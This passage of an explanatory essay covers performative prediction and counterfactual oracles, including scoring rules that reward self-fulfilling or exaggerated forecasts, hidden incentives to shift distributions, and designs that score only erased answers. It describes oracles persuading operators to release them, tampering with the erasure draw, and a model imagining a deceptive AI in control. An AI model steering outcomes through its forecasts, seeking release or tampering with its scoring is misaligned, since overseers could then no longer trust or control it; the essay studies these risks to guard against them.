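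The most direct remedy is to make some decisions at random. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes rolling two dice and, if both show one, letting a coin flip decide the policy. The relevant prices are for contracts that count only when the coin decides.

That last condition matters most. Suppose the river town decides by coin toss in 5 percent of storms and the engineers decide the rest as before. If the contracts cover every storm, the correct prices barely change, to 0.080 and 0.172. If the contracts cover only the storms decided by coin toss, and all other bets are refunded, the correct prices are 0.05 and 0.40. They stay correct even if officials use them to decide what to do in the other 95 percent of storms, because those storms don't affect what the contracts pay.

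Randomising has drawbacks, though. In a few severe storms, the gates will stay shut because of a coin toss. Traders also have less reason to research a contract that usually ends in a refund. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* points out that a company hoping to win a government contract could push up its own price at little risk.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a decision-maker should ever treat a choice as evidence. Their standard example is Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

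Evidential decision theory recommends the choice with the best expected outcome, given that the player makes it. Given that the player takes only the closed box, the expected payment is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Given that the player takes both, it is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. Causal decision theory recommends the choice with the best effects. Because the money is already in place, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, whatever the probability that the closed box contains $1 million. Evidential theorists point out that players who take one box nearly always get $1 million, but causal theorists reply that the money was there before those players chose, and that anyone who could see inside the closed box would tell them to take both.

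Price (2011) describes this as a tension between choosing by causes and choosing only by evidence, and notes that a similar conflict arises over chance. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour had suggested that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem could share one rule for choosing and differ only over whether the player's act counts as an intervention. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* questions whether causal diagrams can settle this. It describes two forecasters, Jim and Kim, one of whom has all the chances right. If it rains in New Orleans, which Jim thought more likely than Kim did, that is a reason to trust Jim and so to expect the bad air he also forecasts in Shanghai, even though neither event causes the other and they share no cause. A causal diagram can therefore be right about the chances without showing what people may treat as evidence.

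For most plans, the theories agree once the decision-maker has the relevant facts. In the example where opening the gates halves the risk, an evidential theorist with only the totals would see a risk of 0.32 with the gates open and 0.16 with them shut, and would leave them shut, which is plainly a mistake. But an official who has seen the radar already knows how severe the storm is, so opening the gates gives the official no further evidence about it. Evidential theorists have long defended their view this way, and Ortega and colleagues make the same point about models that can observe the hidden fact.

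That defence is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem because the predictor has anticipated the choice itself. AI planners could face a similar problem. Suppose the operators of an upstream dam use a copy of the town's planner and have already decided how much water to release. If the town's copy recommends opening the gates, its recommendation is evidence of what the dam's copy recommended, but doesn't affect how much water the dam releases. The forecast with the plan holds the operators' decision fixed by definition. The two theories disagree about whether officials should act on that forecast alone.

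### Can an adviser predict whether people will adopt its plan?

Some philosophers deny that a decision-maker can treat a choice as evidence while still making it. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a sound decision theory must not include the decision-maker's probabilities for the acts they are considering. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

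One argument for the thesis assumes that a person's probabilities show up in the bets they would accept. An official who is offered a bet on opening the gates can win it by opening them, so the offer changes the decision it was meant to measure. Levi also argued that people who foresee their own rationality must be certain they won't take any option they judge worse. Those options are then no longer possible for them, so they have nothing left to decide.

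Wlodek Rabinowicz, James Joyce and Alan Hájek have replied in defence of self-prediction. A bet that disturbs an opinion measures it poorly, but the opinion can still exist. Someone who has ordered coffee every morning for ten years can reasonably expect to order it again while still looking at the menu. Levi's argument also works only for people who are certain how they will judge their options and certain that they will follow that judgment. An official who is 90 percent sure of opening the gates still has a choice to make.

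Even if Spohn and Levi are right, their thesis covers only people predicting their own decisions, not an adviser predicting someone else's. The river town's system can still estimate how often officials will adopt a plan, check the estimate against the records, and treat adoption as evidence of what officials have seen on the radar.

The separation is less clear when officials adopt nearly everything the system proposes. Predicting adoption then amounts to predicting its own proposal, and the problem with bets applies again. A system that gains from correctly forecasting adoption could write plans that make its forecasts come true. A predictor of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose could forecast its own influence without contradiction, because it doesn't choose its outputs for their effects and so isn't deliberating in Levi's sense.

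The system would still have to treat its own report differently from the officials' decision. In a footnote, Heitzig writes that an oracle that models its report as the product of its own parameters should forecast under do(answer = p), citing Ortega and colleagues. The system's recommendation to open the gates gives it no new information about the storm, but the officials' decision may.

This changes the forecast of what happens once officials have read the plan. If they adopt it by coin toss, the town's flood risk is 0.225. If they adopt it in 90 percent of severe storms and 10 percent of mild ones, they still open the gates half the time, but the risk is 0.121 because they open them mostly in severe storms. An accurate forecast has to account for both how often officials follow the system's advice and what information they have that the system lacks.

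## What happens when a forecaster is scored in a world its forecast has changed?

So far, the river town's officials have used a coin or the radar to decide whether to open the gates. Suppose they instead use the system's published forecast, and open the gates whenever it puts the town's risk of flooding at 20 percent or more. Every figure the system could publish would then be wrong, because any forecast of 20 percent or more would cause the risk to fall to 5 percent, and any lower forecast would leave it at 40 percent.

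Let g(p) be the probability of an event once a forecaster has announced p. The forecast is self-consistent if

p = g(p),

and mathematicians then call p a fixed point of g. In the town, g(p) is 0.05 when p is at least 0.20 and 0.40 when p is lower, so g has no fixed point. Other reactions have one fixed point or several, but even then a forecaster may earn a better score by announcing something false.

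### When a self-consistent forecast exists

Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that readers' reactions make accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the replies to his claim. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published the best-known reply in 1954, and Herbert Simon applied their proof to elections the same year.

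According to *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026), the proof assumes that the quantity lies between two finite limits and that g is defined and continuous between them, meaning that it has no jumps. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, then guarantees a self-consistent forecast. For a single probability, g(0) can't be below 0 and g(1) can't be above 1, so g(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1. Because g has no jumps, g(p) − p must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1.

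Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll. For each point above 50 that a poll shows, the candidate loses half a point because supporters stay at home. A pollster who publishes 60 percent will see a result of 55. One who allows for this reaction and publishes 56.7 percent will see a result of 56.7.

Harel collects cases where continuity fails. Newspapers round their polls, and shoppers may treat $40 as much more than $39.99. A jump removes the guarantee of a fixed point, though one may still exist. Rounding does little harm in the election, where publishing 57 percent leads to a result of 56.5. Jumps matter more when a cut-off triggers a decision, as with the town's gates. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite a real case from Wisconsin public schools. Schools often give extra help to students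 whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, and in the Wisconsin data the actual chance jumps at that line.

People may also set out to prove a forecast wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show their coin first. No announcement can then be correct, but they thought such cases had little practical importance. Harel is less sure, and suggests that companies may create shortages to discredit the officials who set price caps.

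### A startup with three self-consistent forecasts

Having several fixed points causes a different problem. In an example from Heitzig, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it affects how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. The chance of success after the oracle announces p is

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

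The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts comes true if the oracle announces it.

Now score the oracle by squared error. The expected penalty has the same form as before, with g(p) in place of a fixed probability:

(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

Honesty got the best score before because only the first term depended on p. Now the second term does too.

| Announced chance of success | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected squared error |
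|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Two of the honest forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, tie at 0.09, although the startup will probably fail after the first and succeed after the second. Two false forecasts, 0 and 1, score better than either, so an oracle that maximises its score will announce that success is either impossible or certain. These two also tie, but only because of the exact numbers in this example. If an announcement of 0 left the startup with a 4 percent chance of success instead of 5, the oracle would score best by announcing 0, and the startup would almost certainly fail.

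In a similar example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and no two forecasts tie for the best score. The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but the best forecast under squared error is that a run is certain. That forecast makes the chance of a run about 0.95, for a penalty of 0.054, while no forecast that leaves the bank probably safe gets below about 0.078. The AI therefore gets its best score by making a run likely, even if it has no preference about what happens to the bank.

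### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

A little calculus shows how large the error is. Write g′(p) for the slope of g, which is how much the true probability moves for each unit change in the forecast. If the forecast with the lowest expected squared error lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of the penalty is zero there, and rearranging gives

p − g(p) = g′(p) × (p − ½).

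The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or equals one half.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under any strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. For each rule, they construct a reaction with a slope below 1 and only one self-consistent forecast, for which a different forecast scores better. They also consider reactions drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. If the scoring rule is also smooth, the probability is zero that any forecast short of complete certainty is both self-consistent and best-scoring.

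*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that brought this subject into machine learning, uses a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, if the forecast probability of heads is p, the actual probability is 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5). A forecast of 0.75 is self-consistent because it makes the actual probability 0.75. The best-scoring forecast is 0.833, which gives heads a probability of only 0.767. This exaggeration lowers the expected squared-error penalty from 0.188 to 0.183. The improvement is small and the error fairly large, but a system that learns from a great many forecasts could learn to exaggerate in this way.

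When a forecast helps to bring about what it predicts, as with this coin, the slope is positive and an overconfident forecast scores best. When the slope is negative, an underconfident forecast scores best. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that give extra care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission, which can prevent the readmission. Suppose each extra percentage point of predicted risk cuts the real risk by half a point, and the self-consistent forecast is 23.3 percent. The best-scoring forecast is then 30 percent, and 20 percent of patients are readmitted. The system overstates the risk because doing so makes the outcome easier to predict.

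To see how large the errors might be in general, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of five probabilities. Random reactions may not resemble those of investors or patients, so these figures are better evidence of how common the problem is than of how large it is in practice.

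A better scoring rule helps only in part. With two outcomes, designers who know a limit on the slope can choose a proper rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. But the stakes then vary enormously, so a forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, such a rule still favours the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A planner faces this harder case if it forecasts how many streets will flood rather than only whether the town will.

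### What repeated retraining settles on

Most developers deploy a model, collect new data and retrain it, rather than searching for the forecast that will score best after people react to it. Perdomo and colleagues introduced two terms for where this can lead. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data people produce in response to it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would score better when each is tested on the data people would produce in response to it. In the coin example, 0.75 is stable and 0.833 is optimal. When a strictly proper rule scores a single probability, "stable" means the same as "self-consistent".

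Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that neither stability nor optimality implies the other. They also point out that stability is much easier to check. Developers can retrain a model on data collected after its deployment and see whether it changes, but to confirm that it is optimal they would need to know how people would react to every alternative model.

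Retraining quickly brings the coin forecast close to 0.75. A model that leaves out its own influence predicts a 0.70 chance of heads, and once that forecast is announced, heads comes up 74 percent of the time. The retrained model predicts 0.74, the next one predicts 0.748, and each round cuts the remaining distance to 0.75 by four fifths.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

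ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data shift for a given change in the model, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its gradient changes. For one number scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the slope of the reaction stays below 1. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together when influence is weak. Once ε reaches γ/β, retraining can fail to converge. Convergence also slows as ε approaches that limit (*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, 2026). Removing 99 percent of the initial gap takes seven rounds with a slope of 0.5 and 90 rounds with a slope of 0.95.

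In later work, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies strong influence using the example of a video site that promotes videos with a high predicted watch time. Suppose a video's quality alone would earn it 10 minutes, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes through promotion. With plain retraining, the predictions keep growing, from 10 minutes to 25 to 47.5 and beyond. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, a standard technique called regularisation. If the penalty divides each new prediction by 4, the predictions settle at 4 minutes.

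The actual watch time is then 16 minutes, so the prediction is still wrong by a factor of four. If promotion affects every video in the same way, the predictions rank them correctly by quality, which may be all the site needs. But a town deciding whether to evacuate needs to know the actual level of risk. Hardt shows that developers can calculate the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining and correct for it, if the strength stays constant.

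When the reaction has jumps, retraining may never settle. The river town's forecasts would alternate between 0.40 and 0.05 forever. Even without jumps, a stable model can be extremely hard to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that the problem is PPAD-hard when influence is strong. This makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that.

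Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They use "no regret" learning methods, whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model on the same data. They prove that a random mixture of the models such a method produces is stable, no matter how people react.

If the town's system refit its forecast to all past storms instead of only the latest ones, the published figure would settle around 20 percent, sometimes just above and sometimes just below. Officials would open the gates in about 57 percent of storms, and the town would flood in 20 percent of them all. No other single figure would have scored better on those storms. But a resident who read "just under 20 percent" would face a 40 percent risk, because officials would have left the gates shut.

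Perdomo had already proved a related result about calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 20 percent chance happen 20 percent of the time, and likewise for other percentages. A forecaster can pass a large set of calibration tests by choosing at random among its own earlier versions, however the world reacts to its forecasts, even if that reaction has jumps. The tests in the methods Perdomo works through change smoothly with the forecast, so they can't distinguish a forecast just below the town's cut-off from one just above it.

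Perdomo also proves that a calibrated forecaster can have the worst possible expected error. Suppose people react so strongly that an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces. Every forecast is then calibrated, but a forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have none. Whether 0 is better than 1 depends on whether the event is a flood or a cure, and neither calibration nor squared error measures that.

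### Seeking influence and drifting into it

Ordinary training treats each recorded outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. This leads towards a stable forecast, one consistent with the outcomes that follow its announcement, without comparing the effects of different announcements. Reinforcement learning can instead treat the announcement as an action, try several, and strengthen those that score better. Because readers' reactions then affect the reward, this leads towards an optimal forecast, even when both methods use the same squared error.

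Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the first kind of system could be safer, because its forecasts are honest and it doesn't choose among fixed points to serve any goal. But it could still do a lot of harm. In Heitzig's startup example, the chance of success is 0.40 if the oracle gives no answer. Suppose an oracle serves many such startups and retrains on their results. It first forecasts 0.40, and 31 percent succeed. Its next forecasts are 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14, and they approach 0.10. Publishing these forecasts eventually cuts the startups' chance of success by three quarters, even though the oracle doesn't choose them for their effects.

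If it had started above 0.80, it would have drifted to 0.90 instead. Whoever sets the first forecast therefore decides what happens to the startups, probably without knowing it. Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities by a fixed rule, so that nobody has to pick one.

Hardt extends the analysis of drift to language models that train repeatedly on a mixture of real text and text written by earlier models, and works out when the starting model stops influencing what later models settle on. This work doesn't test whether the models learn to steer their readers.

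Developers can also accidentally turn drift into something closer to seeking. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour would improve a system's performance but the system learns as though the behaviour wouldn't help. Krueger and his colleagues built small tests to see which training methods reveal such incentives.

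In a test by Krueger and colleagues, a system predicts two numbers that each average zero, so the right prediction for both is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easier to predict. Systems that used ordinary gradient training almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often made the false prediction, although the loss function hadn't changed. Learners that gave up some accuracy in one round had easier problems in later rounds, and the selection step copied them.

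A second test used a game in which cooperating loses an agent half a point now and earns it a full point in the next round. The designers set the agents to maximize only the immediate reward, so they should never have cooperated. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from experience, also did so in three of five runs, without any outer selection. An agent that had been cooperating tended to receive the point from its previous cooperation, and it attributed that point to its current move. This mistake resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

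Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that recommends articles. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Above 60 percent accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below 60 percent they caused less, which suggests that a learner needs some skill before it can benefit from changing its audience. The simulation assumed that recommendations change readers, so it is evidence about the training method, not about how easily real readers change.

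Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so a learner that makes later rounds easier leaves the benefit to another. It worked well in the two small tests, apart from some cooperation in small populations, but not on the news site. It also depends on a delay between the influence and the reward. The startup's oracle changes the outcome that determines its score, so moving it to another startup afterwards would not remove its reward for that influence. Scoring only answers that nobody has read would remove that reward.

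A company could recreate the selection step without a special algorithm. Suppose it builds several forecasters, gives each its own group of startups, and keeps the one with the lowest error. It will drop a forecaster that honestly announces 0.1 and keep one that announces 0, even if nobody trained either to influence investors.

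## Can a forecaster be made to answer as if nobody will read it?

Scoring a forecaster only on answers that nobody has read removes its reward for influencing readers, but forecasts are useless if nobody ever reads them. The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in 2017, hides a few answers at random, scores only those, and lets people read the rest. Because the oracle can't predict which answers will be hidden, it scores best by answering every question as if nobody will read the answer.

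### Erasure events and the reward

Operators can ask this oracle only about something measurable, F, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle gives an answer, o, and a random draw determines whether anyone reads it. Usually the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero before reading the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an erasure event, E, and nobody sees the answer. An automatic system instead stores it, waits for the true value of F and calculates a score, S(F, o).

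Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. Writing E(…) for an average, the oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × E(S(F, o) | E),

which is the chance of an erasure times the average score when one happens. The answer can't change the chance of an erasure, so the best answer is the one with the highest average score during erasures. Nobody reads the answer during an erasure, so it can't change F either:

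E(F | E, o) = E(F | E).

This restores the assumption that makes honest answers optimal under a proper scoring rule. With squared error, the oracle's best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Making erasures rarer slows training but doesn't change the best answer.

In the river town, officials open the gates whenever the published risk is 20 percent or more, so no figure the system could publish would come true. A counterfactual oracle still has a correct answer, 40 percent, because the gates stay shut when officials see no forecast. In storms when officials do see the forecast, they read "40 percent" and open the gates, and the town floods only 5 percent of the time. The published figure doesn't match what happens, but it serves its purpose by getting the gates opened. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that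 people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to prevent themselves from coming true.

Each erasure leaves the town without a warning. If the town hides one forecast in 20, its average flood risk rises from 0.05 to 0.0675. Data from the erased storms also reflect how a town that is used to forecasts behaves without one, which may differ from how a town that never had an oracle behaves. Suppose officials used to open the gates in half of all storms on their own judgment, but now wait for the oracle. The town's flood risk was 0.225 before it had an oracle but is 0.40 during an erasure, so the oracle will learn to report 0.40.

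Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle for a much worse case than a badly calibrated flood warning. They assume that some possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that an ordinary oracle would get the highest possible reward once free, so it would give that answer. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from giving that answer, because either nobody reads it or the reward is already fixed at zero.

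This argument requires both the automatic scorer and the random draw to be secure against tampering. With squared error as a penalty, zero is the best possible score, so an oracle that could influence the draw would score better by making sure people read its answer. The oracle also has to optimize only its score on the current question. If it optimized later scores too, it could use a published answer to make a later hidden question easier, much as some learners did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

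### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the oracle's forecast, the companies earn fixed profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers see it, a company earns 70 percent of its original profit plus 60 percent of the profit the oracle predicted. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input was the company's identity, and it learned only from erased answers.

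Take the company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. If the oracle announces 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. To find a forecast p that comes true after publication, solve

p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p,

which gives p = 10.5.

| Forecast | Profit if nobody sees it | Profit if investors see it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

During training, the network's error on erased answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not, because the training never used them. The network had learned the middle column of the table, while the right-hand column applies when investors can read the forecast. Once the network has learned the hidden profits exactly, every company earns 30 percent more than its published forecast. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the average squared error on published answers is about 19.

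An oracle trained on published answers would do better by that measure, because it would settle on 10.5 for this company and be exactly right. The experiment therefore shows the drawback of the counterfactual design more clearly than its benefit. Each company has only one self-consistent forecast and profits involve no chance, so an oracle has little to exploit.

The benefit is easier to see with Heitzig's startups, where retraining on published forecasts pushed the oracle's forecast down towards 0.10. A counterfactual oracle announces 0.40, the chance of success when no forecast is published, so nobody has to choose among the three self-consistent forecasts. It keeps announcing 0.40 because it never trains on results that follow publication. Only 31 percent of the startups succeed after the announcement, so the forecast is nine percentage points too high, but it doesn't push the success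 rate any lower.

A later post, *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019), shows that the oracle doesn't need a reward. A system that predicts the next observation from the earlier ones can also give the counterfactual answer, if its record includes a special message, e, whenever an erasure occurs. The operators ask for a prediction that assumes e comes next. They can also ask for one without that assumption and compare the two. For the company that would earn 6, the answers would be 6 and 10.5, and the gap of 4.5 is a rough measure of how much the forecast could move events. To give the second answer, the system has to look for a self-consistent forecast, so it would be safer to keep that answer from investors.

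### Blank screens that exist only in a model

Holtman's version of the oracle can act only by displaying text on a screen, and it never hides a real answer. It learns how the world works from ordinary records, then uses that knowledge to build a second model, the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that would best predict events in the planning world and displays it in the real world.

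This avoids the harm of withholding warnings, but it makes learning harder. The oracle has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, and its records contain no such cases. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people asked about something else. If the town's officials asked about school enrolment on the day of a storm, the answer contained nothing about the flood, so they probably behaved as they would have with no answer.

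But people don't choose their questions at random. Suppose officials ask about floods before 90 percent of severe storms and 10 percent of mild ones. The storms they don't ask about are then mostly mild. With the gates shut, the town floods in 16 percent of those storms, compared with 40 percent of an even mix of severe and mild storms. The oracle could correct for this if its records included how severe each storm was. Random erasures need no such correction, but they occasionally leave the town without a warning.

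Everitt and colleagues use a twin diagram, which contains two copies of the world, to show why both versions remove the incentive to influence readers. In the actual copy, an arrow runs from the oracle's answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and react. In the counterfactual copy, nobody reads the answer, so there is no such arrow. The reward depends only on the answer and the state of the counterfactual world, so the oracle can't improve its score by changing what people do. The diagram takes the counterfactual world as given, so it can't show whether an oracle has an accurate picture of that world.

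### Training on questions that are already settled

Many forecasting systems get a similar separation without hidden answers or a planning world. If a developer trains a model on questions whose outcomes are already known, the model's answers can't affect those outcomes. Everitt and colleagues note that once people start using a system trained this way, it keeps acting as if its answers had no effect, whether or not they do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a predictor that relies on this and would learn from a fixed set of data with no feedback from the outside world. Testing on settled questions gives the same protection. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, so their answers could not have changed the outcomes.

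Some researchers doubt that such a model will keep ignoring its influence. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, observe that its training contains no case in which its prediction affected the outcome. A model that forecasts as if it had said nothing and a model that accounts for its readers' reactions would both fit that data perfectly, and they would differ only after release. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, make the same point and add that old data may already contain the influence of earlier models. If last year's model warned the river town and officials opened the gates, this year's model will train on records of dangerous storms that did little damage.

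Random erasure deals with the first of these problems by taking the training cases from the system's real work. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Any case the system handles may become a training case, and the choice is made only after it has answered. As long as the system can't predict the choice, it can't behave one way in training and another way in use. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats the two proposals as the same idea applied to different tasks. Unlike old records, the oracle's training cases include questions on which its answer would have swayed people if they had read it.

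Even so, a system can answer a question about one world while caring about another. Rubi and Johannes compare this to someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer to impress real friends. An oracle that has acquired goals of its own could choose its answers for their effect on real readers. Scoring only hidden answers doesn't encourage an oracle to develop such goals, but it also wouldn't remove goals that came from somewhere else, at least if they barely reduce its accuracy on hidden answers.

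### Plans that nobody reads

Officials also want to know how likely the village is to flood if they open the gates. An erasure can be used to score that forecast only if the procedure tests the plan while the forecast stays hidden, as with Armstrong and O'Rourke's medical treatments.

For the river town, that would mean a machine that sometimes opens the gates during an erasure without anyone having read the forecast. If the machine carries out whatever plan the oracle wrote, then the answer still affects the world. E(F | E, o) depends on o again, and the argument for honesty fails. The oracle would score best by proposing plans with predictable results. For example, it could get a perfect score on its forecast for the village by proposing a plan that was certain to flood it.

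The plan therefore has to come from somewhere else. Engineers could write "open the gates" in advance, and the oracle could forecast the result but could not alter the plan. This would also keep a machine from carrying out a plan that no human has checked. Since nobody reads the forecast in these storms, the oracle learns the execution effect without the publication effect.

It would learn very slowly, though. Suppose the town hides one forecast in 20 and tosses a coin to decide whether the machine opens the gates. After 200 storms, the oracle has ten scored forecasts, about five of them with the gates open. The village has a 0.30 risk of flooding in each of those five storms, so there is about a one-in-six chance that it stays dry in all of them. If it does, an oracle with no other information could conclude that the plan is harmless to the village. A town on a river can't run thousands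 of these tests in a day, as a website could.

Asking more questions at once helps a little. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow any number of questions within one erasure and add up the scores, so a planner could use a single hidden storm to test forecasts for the town, the village and every road between them. The oracle then gets more detail about each storm, but the number of storms stays the same.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people can read and act on. It can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. To score its advice about which research project to fund, they suggest funding both its choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. People carry out this oracle's plans, so they can judge the results, but its answers influence events again. Armstrong and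 O'Rourke warn against using it where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely. If the list contained only six gate schedules that engineers had already approved, the possible damage would at least be limited.

### Second opinions and rival oracles

People who don't get an answer tend to look for one elsewhere, and this can undo the effect of an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If they did, the first oracle would learn to predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The operators want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when both answers stay hidden, but the first oracle would give them E(F | E₁).

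Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle to forecast the earnings of the company that would earn 6 if investors saw no forecast. Investors who can't see one oracle's forecast read the other's. Oracle A starts by forecasting 6. When oracle B's answer is randomly hidden, investors read A's and the company earns 7.8, so B learns to forecast 7.8. When A's answer is hidden, investors read B's 7.8 and the company earns 8.88, so A learns to forecast 8.88. The forecasts keep rising until both reach 10.5, which is the self-consistent forecast that the procedure was meant to avoid, even though each firm has followed the procedure correctly.

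Rubi and Johannes describe the same thing happening if OpenAI and DeepMind each asked a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. If there were several self-consistent forecasts, the oracles could end up at any of them without anyone having chosen it.

Independent erasures barely help. If each firm hides one answer in 20, both answers are hidden in only a twentieth of the cases that A learns from, and the forecasts settle at about 9.98. The firms could solve the problem by using a single random draw to decide when to hide both answers. Investors would then have no forecast to read in those cases, the company would earn 6, and both oracles would learn to forecast 6. Two departments of one government could easily arrange this. Competing firms would have to agree on which questions count as the same, and each would be tempted to look at its own forecast anyway.

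One oracle can replace another even if they are designed differently. In Spiro's test, the errors of the three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, a town that hides one model's forecast can probably get a very similar one from another company's model within a minute.

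A single oracle can cause the same trouble if people ask it twice. Rubi and Johannes expect users to rephrase a question whose answer was hidden. Any answer those users then read can affect the outcome that the automatic system uses to score the hidden answer. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical case in which operators keep repeating a question because the answer keeps changing, until the predictor settles on a forecast that comes true. This can happen even if the predictor has no concept of itself, as long as it treats its last published forecast as one more fact about the world.

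The remedy is to withhold all forecasts on the topic until the outcome is known. For one storm, this means a few days without a flood forecast, but a question about the economy in ten years would require withholding forecasts for a decade, which no government is likely to accept.

### What a model infers from being ignored

Some designs skip the training on hidden answers and instead instruct a model to predict as if nobody will read its answer. Hubinger and colleagues consider this for powerful language models, which people steer by describing a situation and having the model predict what comes next. They worry that, because people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, a model told that nobody will read its answer might infer an unusual cause, such as a deceptive AI having already taken control. It would then predict what happens in that world, and its output could include text that such an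 AI would write.

How serious this is depends on how often answers are ignored for innocent reasons. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to people ignoring its answer for some sinister reason. If its operators also erase one answer in 20 at random without reading it, only about 0.2 percent of ignored answers have a sinister cause. If they erase one in a million, about 99 percent do. Frequent, well-publicised erasures should therefore keep the world the model predicts fairly normal.

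Hubinger and colleagues recommend something close to this. People would commit in advance to ignoring the model's output whenever a truly random number generator gives a certain result, then have the model predict what happens given that result. The researchers aren't fully satisfied with this method, because the model might treat that result as evidence that somebody had tampered with the generator. This is less likely with a counterfactual oracle trained on real erasures, because its training includes many hidden answers that were followed by ordinary events.

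At the extreme, the assumption may contradict everything the model knows. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains the difficulty using the definition of conditional probability:

P(Y | hidden) = P(Y and hidden) / P(hidden).

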